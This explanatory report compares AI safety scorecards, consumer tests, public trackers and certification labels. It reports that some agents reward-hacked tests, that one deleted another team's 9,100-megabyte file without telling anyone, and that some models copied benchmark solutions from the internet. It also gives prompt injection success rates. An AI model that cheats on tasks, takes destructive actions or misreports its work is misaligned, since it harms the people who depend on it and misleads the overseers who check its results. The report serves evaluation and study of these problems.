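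FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, news reports and similar sources. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies, which few companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

FLI left the grading to seven outside reviewers, six of them academics and one the founder of a youth advocacy group. Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a letter grade in each. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to safety incidents and another to benchmarks. FLI converted the letters to numbers on the US college scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A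 company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
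| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### From six grades to one

Anthropic's six letters, in the order of the table, convert to an average of:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

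The published score is 2.66 because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the exact domain scores and appears to round down when it assigns letter grades. A domain score of 2.69, for example, would appear in the table as a C+ (2.3). Earlier editions fit the same pattern. In FLI's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI got a D for a score of 1.23, which is closer to a D+.

Rounding down also explains why the table gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+. But the report's text gives the same score as a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so someone who read only the table would think its grade had fallen.

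The overall score also depends on FLI's decision to count all six domains equally. Someone who considers existential risk too speculative to grade could leave that domain out, which would raise Anthropic's average to 2.80, a B-:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 5 = 2.80

Someone who considers it the most important domain could count it twice, which would lower the average to 2.37, a C+:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 2 × 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 7 = 2.37

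The order of the top four companies is much more robust than their grades. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. The main exception is Risk Assessment, where OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic before rounding, so OpenAI would rank first if that domain had almost all the weight.

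Lower down, small choices matter more. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, and averaging the rounded letters would reverse their order. xAI owes much of its low position to an F in Current Harms, where the reviewers cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. Without that domain, xAI's letters would average 0.54, against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai, and it would move from seventh place to fifth. (The exact scores are too close to say whether they would give the same result.)

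Weighting the domains equally also gives the indicators unequal weights. If a reviewer counts every indicator in a domain equally, each of the four in Governance makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1/60. But reviewers may weight indicators differently, so outsiders cannot work out how much a particular indicator affected a grade.

### What gets lost in a single letter

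The three companies with an F overall received it for different reasons. xAI has published a safety framework and done some testing, but its record of real harm is bad. DeepSeek gave the reviewers little to assess. Mistral had no framework, did poorly on the benchmarks and, in the reviewers' view, played down the risks of advanced AI.

The overall grade can also mislead some readers. Meta finished ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but did worse than both in Current Harms, where one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. A parent might reasonably care more about that domain than about the other five.

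Even a domain grade combines very different things, so readers can't tell from the grade alone whether a company does something they object to. Anthropic's B- is the best grade in Current Harms, partly because its models did well on the benchmarks. But the reviewers also criticised its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's rules forbid fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but allow AI to help choose targets.

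The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panel disagreed. A B and a D average to a C, as do two Cs. Reviewers differed over the governance of some lower-ranked companies. Some found too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

The written comments are often more useful than the letter grades. The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run uplift trials on the flagship models in the Index. OpenAI told FLI that some external testing had finished only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. The report also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

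The grades also leave out anything that happened after FLI stopped collecting evidence, which was six days before the date on Anthropic's Fable 5 card and well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Scores are hard to compare across editions, because FLI used 42 indicators in the first edition and has changed some of the reviewers since. Anthropic scored 2.13 in 2024, 2.64 in the summer of 2025 and 2.66 in 2026, and the rise from 2025 to 2026 is far too small to show that anything improved.

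### What other scorecards measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, grades only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 percent, so most of the 12 could improve a great deal by using provisions that already exist.

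In this study, firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". But the scores only cover promises, which companies can break. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also get credit for having danger thresholds even if it set them too high to be useful.

The weights matter more here than in FLI's Index. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. OpenAI did better on the first two, and Anthropic on the last two. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by 32.7 percent to 29.3. G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent, would fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.)

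The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. FLI's reviewers criticised the new version for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause on its own. SaferAI's public ratings, updated in July 2026, provide more current scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose. It checked whether 13 developers had published information on 100 subjects, such as the sources of their training data and the energy they used. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. A developer can earn points for publishing evidence that its model is dangerous, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

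A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the evaluation. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left that work to the researchers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent in 2024.

The average fell by 17 points in the same period. Wan and colleagues see this as a decline in transparency, but they had replaced many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so part of the fall probably comes from the stricter indicators. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

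A third group of researchers checked whether companies had kept their commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI received a yes on 25 of the 30 questions, Anthropic on 24, Google on 23 and Apple on only 4.

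Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers before discussing the rest. They initially disagreed on about seven answers per company, while the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only one answer. Some points were also very easy to earn. The commitment on watermarking audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2 percent, partly because companies that make neither got full marks.

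AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on their actions to avert catastrophe, giving more weight to those Stein-Perlman considered most important. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post introducing the current version, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" but thought them much better than nothing. One reader of the post asked what a score of 100 percent, or 37 percent, would mean, which is a fair question about any scorecard that adds up unlike things. FLI lists the site's last update as September 2025.

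### Where the rankings agree

The table ranks five large developers on four of these scorecards. xAI made no commitments to the White House, so it does not appear in the last row.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Safety practices as a whole | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Stelling and colleagues | Promises in safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI |
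| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of kept commitments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

Anthropic ranks first or second on all four scorecards, and xAI ranks last wherever it appears. This agreement is some evidence that the order does not depend on one organisation's opinions, but it is weaker evidence than four independent studies would provide. FLI used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of research papers for Existential Safety. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the transparency index and the White House study. All the scorecards draw heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot.

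Meta ranks above Google DeepMind on one scorecard and below it on another because the scorecards measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, since Meta's framework contains more concrete threat scenarios and Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. That one-point gap is close to a tie on a scale that requires so much judgement. AI Lab Watch, which also counted things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

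The differences are larger outside this group. IBM has by far the best transparency score but satisfied only 53 percent of the White House indicators. DeepSeek scored higher than Meta for transparency, yet FLI's reviewers gave DeepSeek a failing grade and Meta a D+.

The percentages are not comparable across graders. Researchers gave OpenAI 83 percent on the White House commitments after looking for public signs that it had done what it promised. SaferAI gave it 33 percent after comparing its written policy with the standards of much older industries.

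### Grading from public information

FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not grade companies' spending on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. An embedded evaluator could look into some of this, as METR did when it read the private version of Anthropic's risk report.

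Stelling and colleagues reply that safety frameworks exist so that outsiders can hold companies to them, so companies should put their practices in writing. This argument is convincing for promises about when to pause development, but less so for security. Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study scored zero for protecting model weights, and Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness about security could weaken it.

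A related objection is that scorecards reward paperwork. EleutherAI, a research group, argued that the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, gave too much weight to things companies could easily fix on paper without really changing. FLI's Index has some of the same weakness, since companies with no safety framework got slightly better grades on safety frameworks for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

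FLI's reviewers can correct for this when they have evidence of what a company actually does. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company, although its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper. But they had no such evidence for the companies that disclose least. Low grades put useful pressure on these companies to publish more, but they are not proof of bad practice. Organisations that perform well sometimes withhold information too, as when some of the cleanest restaurants in Arizona kept their hygiene grades off the internet.

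### The reviewers and the publisher

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, naming Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. On the Index's website, FLI quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". His judgment could come from the evidence, a view he already held, or both.

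FLI says it picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it said it preferred academics to people from industry to avoid such conflicts. That removes most financial conflicts but does not produce a range of opinions. The reviewers' views probably affect the harshness of the grades more than the ranking, since the top four companies stay in the same order when the Existential Safety category is left out. FLI could test this by giving the same evidence to a second panel that included people less worried about catastrophe. It could also publish the individual grades without the reviewers' names, which would at least show how much the current reviewers disagree.

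FLI also affects the grades by selecting the companies, the indicators and the evidence. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and on another for answering FLI's survey. A company can have sensible reasons for doing neither. If reviewers counted every Information Sharing indicator equally, each could change the overall score by about 0.07. That is small, but OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+ and Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-.

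Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This criticism is fair for some indicators, such as whether companies stop customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework. At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral promised to publish one, and FLI found in 2026 that it still had not. Openness is no disadvantage for transparency either, as developers of open models outscored the others on average in the 2025 transparency index.

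### Grades for companies, read as grades for products

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The mistake is easy to make. Krishan's headline calls Anthropic the "safest" AI company, in quotation marks, but FLI's reviewers gave it a C+ and a D+ for Existential Safety. A reader who sees only the headline could take it as a recommendation to use Claude for anything.

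A company's grade is some evidence about its products, because a developer that tests carefully and listens to its staff is more likely to find and fix faults. But whistleblowing policies and lobbying have little bearing on how a homework app behaves with a child, and FLI may not grade the company that makes the app, so somebody has to test the app itself.

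## How consumer organisations and public trackers rate AI products

Consumer organisations test products as customers receive them. For AI, this means testing the whole app, including its age settings and parental controls, not only the model behind it. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit known to many parents for its age ratings of films and games, does this for products that children use. Its Youth AI Safety Institute rates risk as minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable. In 2026 the Institute rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk and xAI's Grok an unacceptable risk, according to Common Sense Media's list of reviews. Human experts do the testing, though the Institute plans to automate more of it.

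### Testing Google Search with children's accounts

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) shows how the Institute reaches a rating. It covers AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above the search results, and AI Mode, a chatbot inside Search. The Institute had reason to choose these features, since its survey found that 75 percent of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results, and Google offers no setting that turns the features off while keeping the rest of Search.

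From 19 May to 1 July 2026, researchers searched from accounts they had set up for an 11-year-old under parental supervision and a 15-year-old without it. Google's SafeSearch filter was on throughout. They entered more than 2,600 prompts, including 652 about mental health, 180 homework assignments and 600 based on standard tests of bias and toxicity. Many of the prompts imitated how children write.

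Some prompts stood alone, and others formed a sequence. One sequence revealed a difference between AI Overview and AI Mode that single questions would have missed. A tester searched for extreme weight-loss tips and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. AI Overview, which answers each search separately, suggested skin conditions such as eczema. AI Mode connected the mark to the earlier searches, identified it as a sign of habitual purging and urged the user to get emergency care.

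The researchers judged that 214 of the mental health prompts given to each feature clearly called for a helpline or a medical referral. The table shows how often each feature provided one.

| Subject | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All 214 prompts | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

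The Institute requires 95 percent rather than 100 because crisis services aim to help everyone, but human staff do not manage to. Both features fell so far short overall that they would also have failed a somewhat lower threshold.

A search engine that added a helpline to every answer would score 100 percent on this measure, and the report gives no rate for unnecessary referrals. It argues that unnecessary referrals do no harm, but the research it cites is about asking people whether they have suicidal thoughts, which is not quite the same as showing them a helpline they did not ask for. The report is also too confident in its estimate of the stakes. It multiplies the US suicide rate by Google's 270 million US users to get about 38,000 deaths a year, and says that a system that detected 95 percent of warning signs would still miss about 1,900. This assumes that each of those 38,000 people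 makes exactly one relevant search. Most of them would also be adults.

Other results were mixed. AI Mode completed all the homework testers gave it. Both features correctly answered at least 85 percent of questions with known answers, such as who holds a public office, but AI Overview accepted about half of the false premises testers gave it. When a tester asked how Common Sense Media had rated a new Snapchat feature, AI Overview invented a rating and findings. Both features did well at turning down romantic attachment.

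### From the tests to "unacceptable risk"

The Institute grades products on eight principles, such as fairness and responsible use of data. The AI Safety Index averages its domains, but the Institute instead considers how severe and how likely each harm is. A severe harm that happens often enough makes the whole product unacceptable, however well it does elsewhere. Five kinds of harm, including assisting suicide and encouraging eating disorders, count as "Red Lines", and Google's features failed on all five.

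This rule suits a parent better than an average would, because good homework answers do not make up for a missed crisis. But it also hides a difference between the two features, which share one rating. AI Mode passed the 95 percent threshold for suicidal thoughts, and AI Overview's results caused the failure on that Red Line. A parent who sees only the rating will not learn that AI Mode was much safer in this respect.

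The rating also depends on who controls the product. The Institute had earlier rated Google's separate Gemini chatbot, in its versions for children, teenagers and schools, as high risk rather than unacceptable. It attributes the difference to design. For example, parents must switch Gemini on for a child under 13, and schools can block it. Parents could not have learned about these controls from a test of the underlying model.

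Google saw a draft of the report and could correct factual errors, but had no say in the rating. After publication, it disputed the test design. According to Android Authority's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026), Google called many of the prompts "ambiguous and contrived" and said the report did not reflect how people typically use Search. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reports that Google could not reproduce many of the results.

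Google's complaint about typical use is partly right. The tests measure how often the features fail on prompts like these, which is not enough to calculate how often an ordinary child will get a dangerous answer. But most children never have a crisis, so a sample of typical searches would include too few crises to test well how the product handles them.

The complaint about reproduction is weaker. In the Institute's history tests, 43 percent of repeated queries produced materially different answers. Google had also told the Institute before publication that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, which would make the original failures harder to find. It would be a better check if another group ran the full set of prompts several times and compared the rates.

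Outsiders may find the product difficult to test, because Google flagged and removed many of the test accounts. The Institute partly welcomed the removals because they show that Google can detect dangerous activity, but they also show that a company can shut out the people testing its product. Google offers evaluators a test environment, though a product may behave differently there. The Institute asks for protected accounts on the live service and for new tests every three months until Google fixes the failures.

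### Advice to parents, and money from AI companies

The full assessment is 40 pages, so few parents will read it. Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* gives them the rating and explains how a search can turn into a conversation with a chatbot. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reports that the Institute advised schools that students should stop using AI Search until administrators can disable it. This advice is hard to follow because the AI answer appears automatically above the links, and blocking Google would also remove the ordinary results. Android Authority mentions that AI Overviews can be turned off, which is the kind of practical detail worried parents need most.

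The Institute takes money from AI companies, including the makers of some of the products it evaluates, and says that it alone controls its standards and results. The assessment does not name these companies, so readers cannot tell whether they include Google or its competitors. Common Sense Media and OpenAI also announced a partnership on AI guidance for families in 2024 and jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's AI safety in early 2026. None of this shows that funding or partnerships affected a rating, but parents who compare the ratings of competing chatbots should be able to see which companies fund the Institute.

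### Consumer Reports and Which?

Consumer Reports, the largest consumer testing organisation in the United States, has traditionally protected its independence by buying products at ordinary shops and refusing advertising. Members' fees, donations and grants pay for much of its work. In 2025 it tested voice-cloning products from six companies by trying to copy a person's voice from a recording. Four of the six (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed, and only asked the user to tick a box. The person at risk is someone whose voice a fraudster copies, and who may never have heard of the product. Customers are unlikely to mention the problem in reviews, because the missing safeguard makes the product easier to use.

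Which?, a British consumer organisation that gets much of its income from subscribers, tested six AI tools in late 2025 with 40 questions on everyday subjects such as money, law, health and travel. Experts scored the answers. Perplexity came first with 71 percent, ChatGPT scored 64 percent and Meta AI came last with 55 percent. One question contained a deliberate mistake about the annual limit on deposits into a tax-free British account. ChatGPT and Copilot missed it, and a saver who followed their advice could have broken the rules.

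These scores are easier to use than most of the evidence on AI, because the questions resemble those that people ask. But 40 questions are too few to separate tools that scored within a few points of each other, and the companies have since replaced the models. Buying products anonymously is also less useful for testing AI than for testing washing machines. Shops will still sell the same washing machine months later, but a company can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. The score therefore needs a date and, where possible, a model version.

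### A public tracker for AI agents

Public trackers deal with updates by running the same tests on each new model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models, though few have results for every benchmark. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It finds new attacks through public competitions. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded.

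Most press coverage of the launch concerned reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One model deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

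| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did badly on this test, but two closed models did worse. A brand can also be a poor guide, since one Google model cheated about eight times as often as another. Small gaps between scores mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a second run could easily change its rank among close competitors.

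Open-weight models had the worst results on prompt injection (hidden instructions in what the agent reads). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, gives a 94.3 percent chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The chance was 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

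Faisal reports Nvidia's figure as the share of 15 attempts that succeeded, which would mean a far weaker model. If every attack had the same independent chance p of success, then:

1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.943, which gives p ≈ 0.17

About one attack in six would succeed. That is still a bad result for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because an attacker can keep trying.

Readers can use the tracker to choose a model for a particular job. The prompt injection score matters most for an agent that handles email, while the cheating score matters most for one that writes software unsupervised. Google's newest models did much better on prompt injection than on cheating, so an overall ranking would mislead some buyers. The scores do not cover the safeguards or permissions that a company adds when it builds a product on one of these models.

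Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test. Nvidia's poor result suggests that a partnership does not guarantee a good score. Gray Swan keeps test items private to stop developers from gaming the benchmark, so readers cannot check it.

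### Public tests and how models get around them

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and publishes everything. In November 2024, it tested 24 models on the same five public benchmarks, which cover subjects such as discrimination, fraud and violence. Developers had chosen which safety tests to report, so their models were almost impossible to compare. Only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark already had a full, current public result, and *HELM Safety* supplied the rest.

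Some of its benchmarks are multiple-choice, while others ask for free-text replies, which another AI model grades for harmfulness. One benchmark, XSTest, mixes safe and unsafe requests so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The questions are public, so models may have been trained on them. The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced nearly all the models tested.

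Agents can also look up answers during a test. US government evaluators at NIST found four cases of OpenAI models, three of GPT-5 and one of o3, using solutions from the internet to solve tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later audited 1,518 records of 22 models working on 23 tasks and found much more of this. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so a leaderboard that only counts passes would have overstated their ability by more than half. Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately reduced the cheating but did not end it.

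### Arena and the popular vote

Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates ratings that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

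P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A 100-point lead means the higher-rated model wins about 64 percent of votes, excluding ties. A 20-point lead means it wins about 53 percent, a difference few users would notice.

The votes measure which answer readers prefer. They are a fair test of tone, clarity and layout, but a worse test of accuracy, because voters often cannot tell when an answer is wrong and can choose a mistaken one that sounds confident.

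Companies can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025 Meta took second place on Arena's leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found a wider problem. Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises the score even if the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Private testing also gives a company more examples of what Arena's visitors ask, which it can use in training.

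Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said its policy on testing before release was public and open to all developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Neither point removes the statistical problem. Someone choosing a chatbot can reasonably use Arena to make a shortlist and then try a few of their own tasks on each model, but should ignore differences of a few places in the ranking.

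### Collections of reported incidents

Some public trackers count reports of failures instead of running tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sources such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI model sorted the reports and rated 121 as severe, but nobody verified the events. Such a collection can reveal a fault that no tester thought of, but not which product is safest, because a popular agent will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it fails less often.

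These collections can also present test findings as actual harm. OECD's *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. It states that the case qualifies because use of Google's system had directly led to harm to children, but the Institute's findings came from adults using test accounts.

### Which rating to use, and what is missing

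| A user's question | Where to look | What it will not show |
|---|---|---|
| Does this product suit my child? | Common Sense Media | How often an ordinary child will meet a failure |
| Does it give good everyday advice? | Which? | Whether the result holds after an update |
| Could someone use it against me? | Consumer Reports' voice-cloning test | Risks from products outside the test |
| Which model should run my agent? | Gray Swan | How safe the finished product is |
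| Which chatbot's answers do people like? | Arena | Whether the answers are true |
| What has gone wrong for other users? | Reward Hacking in the Wild | How common the problem is |

Someone choosing one assistant for tax and health queries on a limited budget would have to combine several of these sources, which use different scales and often test different versions of the product. None of them both covers accuracy, privacy, safety and price for a named app and stays up to date. The consumer organisations test products but publish at long intervals. Arena and Gray Swan, which update often, test models rather than products.

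A review of the big chatbots will not reveal problems specific to smaller products, such as weak age checks in a homework app that runs on a well-known model but has only a few thousand users. The Institute did all its Google testing from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and even there the features sometimes gave American users British or Australian helplines. Families in other countries, or who search in other languages, cannot assume that the results apply to them. The assessment also left out the long-term effects of using AI search, which a six-week test cannot measure.

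Ratings give the least help to people who did not choose the AI system that affects them. None of the ratings in the table covers such systems. Job applicants and tenants cannot open a test account on the software that screens them, and neither can a consumer magazine unless the employer or landlord agrees. A tester could submit matched applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, but would need a great many to detect a modest bias.

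## Labels, seals and certificates for AI systems

A certifier can examine hiring and tenant-screening software that consumer magazines cannot, because companies that want a certificate give the certifier access. A maker of hiring software, for example, might hand over its records and let an assessor interview its staff in return for a mark it can show employers. But the company decides whether to apply, and it usually has a say in what the certificate covers.

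### How a certificate is produced

Certification works in much the same way for AI as for electrical goods or organic food:

1. A standards body, government or foundation writes a standard, which is a list of requirements that an outsider can check.
2. A certifier offers to assess companies against it. In established schemes a separate accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, first checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
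3. The company applies, and the two sides agree on the scope, which may be the whole business, one department or one product.
4. An assessor gathers evidence from documents, interviews, records and sometimes tests. The company corrects any faults.
5. Someone who took no part in the assessment reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant the certificate.
6. The company displays the mark for a fixed period, often three years.
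7. The certifier returns for shorter checks, known as surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the standard.

A certificate based on a weak standard is weak evidence of trustworthiness, however careful the assessor. A company may also leave the mark on its website after the certificate is withdrawn, so checking the certifier's register, if there is one, is safer than relying on the logo.

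### A company, a service or a product

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. They must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of their systems, and correct problems they find. ISO does not issue certificates, so independent certifiers check whether organisations meet the requirements.

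The standard lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one company lets its tax chatbot give wrong answers 5 percent of the time, records its reasons, measures the error rate every month and acts when the rate exceeds the limit. A rival does the same with a limit of 1 percent. Both could earn the certificate, and a customer could not tell from it that one chatbot may make five times as many mistakes. For this reason, certifiers' rules forbid companies to put a management certificate on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified.

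In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of governing or assessing AI, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance and for covering a system's whole life, but "none" for evidence of impact and for giving the market a usable signal. They rated only the Digital Trust Label, from the nonprofit Swiss Digital Initiative, "strong" as a market signal.

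The Digital Trust Label covers a particular digital service, such as a chatbot. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes its 35 criteria, of which 12 concern security, 8 data protection, 9 reliability and 6 "fair user interaction". Outside auditors write a report on each criterion, and an independent committee checks the report. The company must fix any faults before it receives the label. The label lasts three years, with two more audits during that period.

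Consumers could easily misread some of these headings. "Reliability" includes keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. "Fair user interaction" includes treating users equally and not using their data to charge them different prices. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, 11 said or implied that the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of fair user interaction. One interviewee wanted a criterion for how often the AI is right.

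A product certificate can answer that question if it rests on tests of the product. For a washing machine, a laboratory tests a sample, and factory inspectors check that later machines match it. For an AI agent, a certifier could run a fixed set of prompt injection attacks and certify the version that resisted them. But the developer can change the agent the next day, and the certificate would not cover attacks that were not in the set.

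| Mark | What the assessor checks | What a consumer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether any of its products works well |
| Digital Trust Label | Security, data protection, continuity and fair treatment in one service | How often the AI's answers are right |
| Product certificate | Whether one version passed named tests | How it behaves outside the tests or after an update |

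### Labels that companies award themselves

Some labels involve no assessor. Since December 2020, Apple's App Store has shown a privacy label for each app, based on what the developer says about the data it collects. In January 2021 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler spot-checked about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen whose labels were misleading or wrong. Google later introduced similar labels in its store. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular apps there with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent.

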